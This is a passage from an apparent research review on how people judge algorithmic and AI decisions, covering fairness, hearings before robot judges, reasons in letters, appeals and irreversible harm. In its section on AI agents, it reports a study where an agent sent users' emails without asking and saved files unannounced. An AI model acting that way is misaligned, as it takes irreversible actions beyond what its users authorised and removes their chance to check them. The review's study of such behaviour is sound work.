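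Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found a similar worry among employees. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation, participants judged personnel decisions by algorithms less fair than identical decisions by humans. They thought algorithms reduce people to what can be counted and leave out the context. For example, a manager may know that an employee missed her sales target because she was covering for a sick colleague, while a program might use only the missed target. This would explain why a company's staff can consider a procedure less fair after the company adopts an algorithm to remove bias.

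A competing explanation is that people find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly think they understand doctors. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge report evidence for this from five experiments with 2,699 people. If people object because they don't understand the program, any clear explanation of it should help. If they instead fear that it will overlook something about them, an explanation could make them more reluctant by showing that it considers only six measurements.

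### The chance of a perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) locate the problem in how people feel about errors. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, they argue that the first small error bothers people more than the same amount added to an error that is already large. A simple way to represent this is:

felt loss = √error

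Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4 points, while a human is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 points the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 4.5 points. But if the felt loss is the square root of the error, it is √4 = 2 for the algorithm and averages (0 + √9) ÷ 2 = 1.5 for the human. Someone who feels errors this way will accept the human's larger average error for the chance of a perfect answer.

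Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. Participants favoured the method they thought was more likely to produce a near-perfect answer. This explanation fits forecasts, which can be slightly or badly wrong, better than decisions that either succeed or fail. It does not easily explain why about half the students with serious cases in the first Wolfsburg experiment chose the humans despite their lower chance of success.

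### Tasks that seem to need human skills

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, compared people's reactions to four kinds of decisions about workers, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Assigning and scheduling work seemed to need mechanical skills, while hiring and evaluating people seemed to need human ones. Participants found the algorithm as fair and trustworthy as the manager for assigning and scheduling work but less so for hiring and evaluation, partly because they thought it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements. Castelo and colleagues drew a similar distinction between subjective and measurable tasks.

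However, people disagree about how human or mechanical a task is. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) asked 929 people in Germany to test an AI system that would supposedly divide work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 other users. Before each decision, participants rated the task from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical). The average rating for each of the four tasks was between 44 and 50, but individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 27 to 29 points.

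Participants who saw a task as more mechanical accepted the AI's decision more readily, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation in how mechanical they thought it was. Esch and colleagues measured these views rather than assigning them, so it is uncertain whether seeing a task as mechanical increases acceptance. People who already like AI may be quicker to call a task mechanical. A firmer test would describe the same task as mechanical to some people and as human to others. If both groups accepted the AI's decision equally, that would be evidence against the effect.

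### Getting the outcome one wanted

In the same experiment, whether participants got what they had asked for, which Esch and colleagues decided at random, had a much larger effect on acceptance. A favourable outcome raised acceptance by 0.69 points, more than any other factor they studied. By comparison, seeing the task as entirely mechanical rather than entirely human would go with a difference of about half a point. Winners also rated the procedure 0.83 points fairer than losers did, although it was the same for both.

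Explaining the system had no overall effect. Some participants got no explanation, others a short summary of the factors the AI considered, and others a technical account with a diagram of a neural network. An explanation describes a procedure without making it fairer, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Tyler's finding that people care more about a fair procedure than about winning. The participants also knew that no real job or kindergarten place was at stake. Because an AI made every decision, the experiment cannot show whether people resent an unfavorable decision more when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person.

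### Impartiality

Self-interest also affects whether people prefer a human or an AI before a decision is made. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a personnel manager decided whom to hire and one where an AI did. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at +4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). Yet 76.7% preferred the manager. One participant complained that the machine "doesn’t take into account my charm", and on average participants thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job.

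In a second experiment, 369 people chose between a biased human and an AI that ignored characteristics such as race, gender and age, for decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. When the human was biased against them, 81% chose the AI. When they did not know which way the bias ran, 63% did. Even when the bias was in their favour, 37% chose the AI, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

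The shift was smaller when the prejudice was less explicit. In a third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Of those who imagined being respected, 19.3% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on. Most people still chose the human even when they had reason to expect contempt.

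In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested the same idea with real money, though only a few euros. The 192 participants earned tokens by tossing a coin, counting zeros in a grid and solving a logic puzzle. They were then paired six times and chose whether an uninvolved person or an algorithm would redistribute each pair's earnings. Participants chose the algorithm 63.3% of the time when the decision-maker had no information about them except their earnings.

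To make bias possible, Chugunova and Luhan told some pairs and their decision-makers which of two paintings each person preferred. Earlier research had found that people can favour their own group even when they share something this trivial. Almost the same share of participants chose the algorithm when they had this information (63.9%), so fear of bias does not explain its popularity here. A shared taste in paintings may have seemed too weak a source of bias, whereas Claudy's participants had read outright that the human was prejudiced. Participants may also have preferred the algorithm because it followed the fairness judgements of several hundred survey respondents, while the human was a single stranger.

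After seeing the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales, both for fairness and for their own satisfaction. That comparison already allows for what each decision-maker decided. The algorithm also made more decisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness (13% against 3%), and each of these lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points. On average, its inconsistency therefore cost it roughly another 0.14 points:

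(0.13 − 0.03) × 1.38 ≈ 0.14

People can evidently want an algorithm to decide and then like its decisions less than a person's. A poll taken before a system is in use could miss later disappointment.

### Enforcing rules and making them

Even within morality, people distinguish between setting a standard and applying it. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, call the second task moral compliance. They told 259 people about a shoe company that used either an AI or one of its executives to check that its factories met ethical standards. Participants were more inclined to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). A similar experiment described a bank that paid its executives according to profit, which gave a human checker an obvious reason to overlook violations. The difference in favor of the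 AI was larger there (5.24 against 4.21), and participants suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36).

If people prefer the AI because they suspect human motives, the preference should disappear when the AI also has a record of putting profit first. Nyilasy and colleagues told half of 601 participants that the checker they read about, either an AI or an executive, had such a record. The AI's lead barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.30 points. But participants still suspected the executive more than the AI, so the experiment does not settle whether suspicion causes the preference.

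In a final experiment, 302 participants read about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. Some judged whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results in enforcing existing standards, and others judged the same for deciding what the standards should be. On a scale from 0 (favouring the human) to 100 (favouring the AI), the averages were 46.9 for enforcing and 34.5 for deciding. Participants leaned clearly towards the human for deciding but were close to the midpoint for enforcing. The AI's advantage in the earlier experiments did not reappear in this side-by-side comparison.

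Both roles involved the same harm, forced labour, so a difference in stakes cannot easily explain the result. The roles differed in how much discretion the decision-maker had. People might therefore object less to a parole program that checks whether a prisoner has completed a required course than to one that decides how much his remorse should count, even if either could keep him in prison.

### Which explanations predict more resistance at higher stakes

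The fear of being overlooked gives the clearest reason to expect resistance to grow with the stakes. A patient who thinks AI is likelier than a doctor to get her own case wrong can estimate the extra harm she risks:

extra expected harm = (chance the AI errs − chance the doctor errs) × harm from an error

The more harm an error would do, the more a patient has to lose by accepting the AI. Waldman and Martin's respondents did not give errors more weight when the decision was more important, but they were judging decisions about other people. Longoni and colleagues found that the fear of AI overlooking a patient's unique characteristics did not lead people to resist it when the patient was someone else.

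If people object to machines because they believe machines lack a mind, resistance should jump when a decision becomes a moral one but not keep rising with the stakes, because a machine has no less of a mind when more lives depend on it. Higher stakes can cause that jump by adding a moral choice to a technical task, as when measuring a child's spinal injury leads to a decision about whether to risk the child's life to prevent paralysis.

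If people object because a task needs human skills, their resistance should depend only on the task, not on the stakes. Scheduling nurses for an intensive care unit is largely mechanical, although a bad schedule could lead to deaths. Choosing a human in the hope of a perfect decision likewise depends on how unpredictable the outcome is. In the example above, making every felt loss ten times worse would still favour the human, with a felt loss of 15 compared with 20 for the machine.

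Higher stakes can also make people more likely to prefer a machine for its impartiality, because prejudice then does more harm. A defendant who expects a prejudiced judge has more reason to want an algorithm when he faces ten years in prison than when he faces a fine. Outcome favourability predicts that people will object more the more they lose, but not that they will object more to a machine than to a human.

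Experiments that changed only the consequences found weak effects, which fits explanations based on the task better than those based on the stakes. But those experiments mostly involved decisions about a company, a stranger or a public project, whereas people fear being overlooked in their own case. Filiz and colleagues proposed comparing scans for a life-threatening disease with scans for a milder one. This could test whether that fear matters if some participants imagined their own scan and others a stranger's. The deadlier disease should increase resistance mainly among people imagining their own scan if they fear being overlooked, but in neither group if they object because they think the task needs human skills.

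## Being heard before an automated decision

Some patients resist medical AI because they fear it will overlook something unusual about them. Letting people explain their circumstances before a machine decides might ease that fear. Psychologists have known for decades that people consider a procedure fairer when they can speak before the decision is made, which is called the voice effect. But the classic experiments gave people a human listener, so they did not test whether the effect holds when the listener is a machine.

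### Influence and respect

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), John Thibaut and Laurens Walker compared ways of running a trial. People preferred procedures in which the opposing parties presented the evidence and a judge gave the verdict. Thibaut and Walker argued that people preferred these procedures because parties who control what the judge hears also have some control over the outcome.

People may also value voice because asking for someone's view shows respect. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) separated this reason from influence in an experiment that set students a goal for a task. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the goal, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Students who commented too late to change the goal still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never commented, so influence cannot be the whole explanation. Those who commented in time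 rated it fairest. Influence may explain this further difference, although asking people in time is also more respectful than asking them too late.

People can still influence a decision by speaking to a machine. A prisoner who mentions a job offer, for example, gives a parole program another fact to take into account. It is less clear that being heard by a machine shows people respect. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having their own perspective on their case. A program that turns testimony into data may not do that. But the paper also cites research showing that people follow social habits with computers, such as rating a computer more gently when that same computer collects the rating. They might therefore feel that a machine has heard them, whether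 or not it understands anything.

### Hearings before a robot judge

Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In September 2020, they recruited 1,710 people, sampled to match the US population, and gave each person one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In one, John wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens. In another, he asked for bail after police found four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he was awaiting sentencing for manslaughter because a bank teller had died of a heart attack while he robbed her. The decision went against him in every story, and in the manslaughter case he received the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

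In each story, either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and both were described as highly competent. Half the participants read that John had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm judged his credibility and emotions. Half also read that the decision was interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow the reasoning on a flowchart and work out how much each factor mattered. The others read that nobody could describe the reasoning in simple terms.

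Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and their ratings were 0.47 points lower when the judge was an algorithm rather than a human. Averaged across human and algorithmic judges, a hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.31.

The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and recruited 5,086 people. The gap between human and AI judges was 0.58 points. These are the average ratings implied by the published regressions:

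| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Interpretable decision | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

A hearing made the AI judge seem fairer, but an AI judge that held one was still rated less fair than a human judge who held none. Making the decision interpretable did not close the gap by itself either. The difference stopped being statistically significant only when the AI judge offered both and the human judge offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could work where people now get no hearing. A benefits office that decides from paper files, for example, might be able to afford a hearing before a program for every claimant. A court that already holds hearings would not gain this advantage, because the gap does not shrink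 when both judges hold them.

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the value of a hearing before a human and one before an AI, and they conclude that people do not think a hearing before an AI is meaningless. The data support that conclusion, but a hearing before an AI may still be worth less than one before a human. It added less in both experiments, by 0.34 points in the first and 0.13 in the second. The average shortfall, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about 0.17 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

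The fairness gap did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the case. It was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. The difference between the refund and the sentence has a margin of error of about 0.45 points, so the true gap could be the same in both cases or more than twice as large for the sentence. The cases differed in who handled them as well as in their stakes, since a private arbitrator handled the refund and a court handled the others. This may be why participants rated the refund procedure as the least fair, even with a human deciding.

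Participants in the bail experiment also rated how accurate and thorough the judge was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to speak. Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much each belief contributed to the fairness gap. Accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and the chance to speak for only 2%. If these figures are right, people object to a robot judge mostly because they expect worse decisions, and better performance could win many of them over. But mediation analysis is weak evidence of cause, as it was in the parole experiment by Bigman and Gray. The participants were also onlookers guessing how John felt, and a real defendant might care more about who was listening.

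### Reasons that refer to the person's case

People who state their case usually cannot tell whether the decision-maker considered it. The reasons given for a decision can provide some evidence that it was considered, if they refer to the person's circumstances. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of giving reasons with 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German adult population in age, gender and education. Each participant read about three applicants and the letters the authorities sent in reply. An Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. Each participant saw either letters signed by an official or letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

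Each letter gave one of five levels of explanation. Some gave no reason, some said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, and some stated the general criteria without applying them. The two most specific levels applied the criteria to the applicant. The causal explanation was that the daycare centres the mother had chosen had no free places, and the counterfactual explanation was that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

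Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings on a seven-point scale. Each kind of reason raised the average, compared with giving none:

| Reason in the letter | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
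| Counterfactual reason | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Causal reason | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Specific reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones. Human decisions scored at least 0.47 points higher than automated ones when the letter gave no reason or a general one, but only 0.17 points higher with a causal reason and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. With these specific reasons, the gap practically disappeared for the university application and was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker's transfer, but it remained at 0.26 to 0.36 points for the daycare place. By the same estimates, an automated letter with a causal reason scored about 0.64 points higher than an official's letter with no reason.

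This result fits the fear of being overlooked, because a reason specific to the applicant's case is evidence that the case was not overlooked. It may also explain why Esch and colleagues found no overall effect from general explanations of their AI. Those explanations did not cover why a particular participant had lost a kindergarten place.

Seriousness again does not seem to explain the size of the gap. Keeping an asylum seeker away from his sister is arguably worse than refusing a mother a bilingual daycare place, yet automation lowered the fairness rating less for the asylum seeker (0.38 points) than for the mother (0.51). Henning and Langenbach did not ask participants how serious they found each decision, so this comparison is rough. The reasons given for the decisions were also simple facts, such as a lack of places. A machine deciding parole would have to give reasons such as unconvincing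 remorse, which a prisoner could take as proof that it had misjudged him.

### Talking to a conversational AI

The robot judge in the experiments of 2020 and 2021 only listened. Newer systems can converse and ask follow-up questions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied them in *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for real jobs. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

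Job applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a person. They also rated the interview and the recruiter about as highly, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Chicago Booth reports that 80% of applicants who could choose picked the AI. This is strong evidence that people with something to lose will put their case to a machine, but weaker evidence that they feel respected by it, since Jabarian and Henkel suggest that applicants may have chosen the AI for its convenience, standard questions or apparent objectivity. Applicants may also have seen the AI as a way to get their answers to the human who would decide.

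Fulay and colleagues' experiment on losers' consent directly measured whether people felt heard. Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and their views on the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and the hiring of foreign workers. In a later session, they voted on a proposal about each topic and, like everyone in the experiment, lost. The AI collected their views and, for some participants, summarised them for others to see, but it did not make the decisions.

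The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but did not significantly increase their trust in the process. Seeing other participants' views raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not had the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they reacted worse when they lost.

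The difference could also reflect who took part, because the interviewed participants had come back for a second session, while the researchers recruited the others separately. The estimates are also imprecise, with about 45 people in each of the four groups. Still, the result is a reason not to treat feeling heard as a measure of acceptance. A government could interview every citizen with an AI and find that people were highly satisfied with the interviews, but that the losing side trusted its decisions no more than before.

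### When voice has no influence

If a program would reach the same decision whatever people told it, a hearing would serve only to win their acceptance. Some evidence suggests that it could. The letters that mentioned only the "applicable regulations" did not explain why applicants had lost, yet they raised the fairness rating for both human and automated decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design hearings that never change the outcome, or explanations that are soothing but false. These could increase perceived legitimacy without giving the machine a better claim to decide.

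One defence of letting people speak when it won't affect the decision is that they value respect for its own sake. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested a related idea by asking 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary AI hiring systems. Some systems gave applicants the right to ask for a human evaluation from the start. If applicants wanted this right only to avoid mistakes, it should have mattered more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. On average, the right made job seekers 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this figure changed by less than three points as errors became more common. The same was true of a right to human review after a rejection.

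The job seekers may have valued these rights as a sign of respect. But they may also have assumed that a company with a bad program would have careless human reviewers too, in which case the rights would not prevent many more mistakes. The lowest error rate was 10%, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would want the rights if there were no mistakes to correct.

Respect also depends on people believing that someone listened. Chen and colleagues cite Tyler's 1987 work on this point and a 2002 study by Avery and Quiñones, which found that speaking up made a procedure seem less fair when people thought it had little influence. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants assessed their own written work after learning how much their assessment might affect its evaluation. Those who felt that others appreciated their views also tended to see the process as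 more just.

People who lose have the most reason to suspect that they were not heard. One participant whom Fulay and colleagues interviewed afterwards said that a win would mean the others had listened and a loss would mean they had not. Others doubted that anyone had opened their profiles. If people judge whether they were heard by whether they won, a chance to speak will do least for the losers, whose acceptance matters most. Researchers could test this directly by letting people put their case to an AI and then telling half of those who lost that the program had never used what they said. If that half accepted the decision less than people who had never spoken, letting people speak and then telling them they were ignored would be worse than not hearing them at all.

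One arbitration system already lets people check an AI's summary of their case before they know the result. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration organisation, began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued entirely in documents. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties review and correct the summaries. It then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can revise before making it final. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel an arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments. A builder who loses after approving the summary of his case has less reason to feel misunderstood. But the summary doesn't show how much weight his arguments carried, so the final decision still has to give reasons that answer them.

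## Appeal, correction and irreversible harm

People can try to prevent a mistake at a hearing or correct it on appeal. How much an appeal can achieve depends on how much of the harm is still reversible.

### What it means to reverse a decision

Calling a decision "reversible" can mean that someone can undo the action, that someone can repair the harm, or that the person affected has a practical way to obtain either. A health insurer can undo its refusal of an operation with a single letter, but this does not repair the harm if the patient's tumour has spread in the meantime. Nobody can unsend an insulting email, but an apology may repair most of the damage.

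A practical remedy can be missing even when the other two are available. A benefits office may consider a decision reversible because it can restart the payment and pay the arrears, but the decision is permanent for a claimant who does not know that she can appeal, misses the deadline or never gets through on the phone.

Delay can also make a repairable harm permanent. A tenant who waits two weeks for money she is owed can pay her rent late, but after six months she may already have lost her home.

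### How much harm remains

A simple expression shows how these factors combine:

expected lasting harm = p × L × (1 − d × r)

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, L is the loss if nobody ever corrects it, d is the chance that someone detects the mistake and acts on it, and r is the share of the loss that the correction reverses. If either d or r is zero, the whole loss remains. For example, d is lower when a claimant cannot get anyone to look at her case, and r is lower when nobody can repair the harm.

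Suppose that one program stops benefits and another refuses operations. Each is wrong in 5% of cases, and each uncorrected mistake costs the person 100 units of wellbeing. The claimant notices at once that her money has stopped, so let d be 0.8, and let back-payment restore 0.9 of her loss. The patient may never learn that the operation would have helped, so let d be 0.4, and let a late operation restore only 0.25 of the loss. All these figures are invented, but they show how far apart two equally accurate programs can be:

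wrongly stopped benefit: 0.05 × 100 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.4

wrongly refused operation: 0.05 × 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 4.5

The refused operation leaves about three times as much lasting harm, and a better appeals process could not close the gap, because 3.75 units would remain even if it detected every wrong refusal. Without better detection, the program's error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% to bring the harm down to 1.4 units. A hospital would therefore do better to have a doctor check each refusal before it takes effect than to offer a review afterwards. A benefits office could get a similar result by continuing to pay until it has decided the appeal.

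The expression treats detection and repair as independent, although late detection usually means less repair. It also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, which matters a good deal when many people appeal.

### Experiments on the right to appeal

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested whether people think a process is fairer when it allows an appeal. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online application for a bank loan had been rejected. In the story's 24 versions, Kim wanted the money for either a house or a holiday, and the system either worked alone or passed cases to a bank employee when its confidence was low. Only some versions explained how much each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the result.

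The versions also differed in whether and how Kim could appeal the rejection. In some, Kim could not appeal. In others, Kim could object and add information, and the original decision-maker (the system alone or the system with its overseer) would reconsider. In the rest, a new human reviewer would make a fresh decision from the original information.

The right to appeal clearly raised ratings of how fair the procedure was, accounting for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly (p = 0.45), so a second look by the same system seemed to help about as much as a new human reviewer. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. However, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*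 (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on detecting illegal holiday rentals in which people saw a human working with AI more favourably than AI alone.

The appeal made about as much difference for the holiday loan as for the house loan, although participants rated the house loan as much more serious (1.70 against 0.38 on a scale from −3 to +3). This is further evidence that stakes alone change reactions to AI less than one might expect. But the two rejections were about equally reversible, since Kim could apply to another bank in either case, so the result does not show how people would value an appeal against a decision with permanent effects.

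Most of the improvement came from a question about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, which is close to asking whether there was an appeal. Participants were much less convinced that Kim had a say:

| Kim's options | Had a voice in the process | Had influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New decision by another human | −0.65 | −1.30 |

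An appeal raised both ratings but left them below zero, so on average participants still disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence. They may have thought that objecting after an unfavorable decision is a poor substitute for being heard beforehand. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which no version of an appeal improved perceptions of fairness.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers chose between hiring systems that would judge their own applications. A right to human review after a rejection made them about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. An independent audit for bias added only about 7 points, perhaps because an audit gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the decision. Involving a human in the original decision added 27 points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants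 added about 29.

The appeal's value barely changed as errors became more common. The lasting-harm expression shows how much it should have changed if people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. The harm that an appeal removes is:

p × L × d × r

When the error rate p triples from 10% to 30%, the harm removed by an appeal should triple too. If the value job seekers placed on an appeal had risen in proportion, it would have been about 8 points at the lowest error rate and 23 at the highest. Distrust of the company's reviewers could explain why it didn't. Wang and colleagues also suggest that applicants may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Either belief would keep a concern for correcting errors from showing in applicants' choices.

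In *What's the appeal?* (2022), which Wang and colleagues cite, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues found that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out. Caring about speed makes sense if delay reduces what a correction can restore, as when a borrower wins her appeal after another buyer has taken the house.

People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose that a human seems easier to influence, and they found a stronger preference among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. If they are right, people want a human reviewer partly to improve their chances of winning, and those the program correctly turned down want this as much as those it wrongly turned down.

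### Agents that act before anyone can check

Experiments on stakes have rarely tested whether it matters that harm can be undone. Filiz and colleagues varied how much a company stood to lose, and Renier and colleagues varied how badly a mistake hurt John, but neither experiment separately varied whether the damage could be repaired. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), no earlier empirical work had established whether stakes or reversibility matters more when people delegate tasks to an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions.

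Their own study is a small first attempt. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files and send messages. Each student gave the agent the same five tasks in the same order, in sessions of about 45 minutes. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The researchers made the classifications in the table themselves.

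| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Should ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
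| Check which assignment file to submit | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent less with the email than with finding the deadline, comparing the internships or checking the assignment, and they wanted it to ask first far more than for any other task. Comparing the email with the internship task comes closest to holding the stakes fixed, since the researchers rated the stakes of both as moderate. Trust was 0.85 points lower for the email, and the wish for the agent to ask first was 2.15 points higher.

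All 20 students said the agent had sent the email without checking with them. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent took an action its user had not authorised, even if it did the job well. Eight students also expressed surprise that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although they could delete it.

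Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust more when an action is both irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. The assignment task fits that conclusion only if we judge it by what the agent did. The researchers classified the task as irreversible because a student who hands in the wrong file may be unable to replace it. But the agent only named a file, and the student could check it before submitting. The agent's action was therefore easy to undo, which may be why students were content for it to proceed.

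Other differences could also explain the result. The students rated the agent's work on the email lowest, so they may have trusted it less on that task because it performed worse. The email also involved another person, and a clumsy message to a professor is embarrassing whether or not the sender can recall it. Because the tasks came in a fixed order, practice or novelty could have affected the ratings. The version of OpenClaw in the study also sent emails without showing them to the students first, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate reversibility from visibility.

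The sample limits the study further. All the students had used ChatGPT and most had used other AI tools, but few had much experience with agents. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be more cautious, which is plausible but untested. The students also knew that the email went to a test account, so nobody risked offending a real professor.

Still, the participants agreed afterwards that the agent suited low-stakes tasks better than high-stakes ones (4.05 out of 5), even though they had trusted it about as much with the high-stakes assignment as with the schedule. Polling people on whether AI should handle "high-stakes" tasks might therefore miss a distinction they make in practice between advice they can check and actions they can't take back.

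Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews before the agent acts, which was the most common request. A preview lets the user stop an email before it is sent and can't be reversed. Similarly, when an operation is refused, a review is most useful before the refusal takes effect.

A better experiment would change only whether the harm can be undone. Participants could read that a program had wrongly refused a woman a mortgage and that she would lose the house she wanted unless the bank corrected its mistake. Half would read that the seller would wait for her appeal, and half that another buyer would sign the next morning. The error rate and the uncorrected loss would be the same for both groups. If the seller's refusal to wait increased objections to the program more than it increased objections to a human loan officer who made the same mistake, irreversibility would count against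 AI in particular.

### Whether a right of appeal is enough

Appeals raise perceived legitimacy in some experiments, and governments and companies can offer them without changing the program that makes the decisions. But these experiments don't establish that a right of appeal makes delegation legitimate. Kim was fictional, and participants were told that the hiring systems allowed an appeal, with no mention of the time or effort it would take. Wang and colleagues point out that real appeals take both and may fail. Their experiment shows that people like having the right to appeal, but it doesn't show how many would use it.

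The number who use it makes a large difference to lasting harm. Where an appeal is the only way to find a mistake, the chance of detection is:

d = share of wronged people who appeal × chance that the reviewer recognises the mistake

Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes they examine. The detection rate of 0.8 in the benefit example then requires every wronged claimant to appeal. If only one in ten does, d falls to 0.08, and the lasting harm rises from 1.4 units to about 4.6:

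0.05 × 100 × (1 − 0.08 × 0.9) = 4.64

Stopping the benefit now does slightly more lasting harm than refusing the operation did, even though back-payment would restore nearly all of each claimant's loss. Someone who knows only that claimants can appeal could easily think the system is much safer than it is.

Lasting harm also depends on who appeals. If appeals come mostly from people who understand the rules and have time to fill in forms, a program that makes equal numbers of mistakes about rich and poor claimants will leave more of that harm with the poor. Lyons and colleagues found a link between desire for control and preferring a human reviewer, which suggests that temperament may also affect who appeals, though preferring one kind of reviewer is not the same as filing an appeal.

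A low number of appeals does not show that people accept the decisions. Among the job seekers, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers who used it. Someone who needs a job may put up with a process she considers improper, and someone who is rejected may decide not to appeal for the same reason.

Some mistakes go unappealed because they benefit the person being judged. A prisoner whom a program wrongly rates as safe will not ask the parole board to reconsider, and anyone he later attacks had no part in the case. Appeals by prisoners can correct wrongful detention but not wrongful release, so they do not reduce one of the main risks of a parole program.

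Human reviewers also make mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues that people should not each have a right of human appeal, because adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The essay traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954. Suppose 100 people appeal and the program was wrong about 20 of them. A reviewer who judges 80% of cases correctly, whether or not the program was right, will correct 16 of the 20 mistakes but also overturn 16 of the 80 correct refusals, so 20 decisions will still be wrong.

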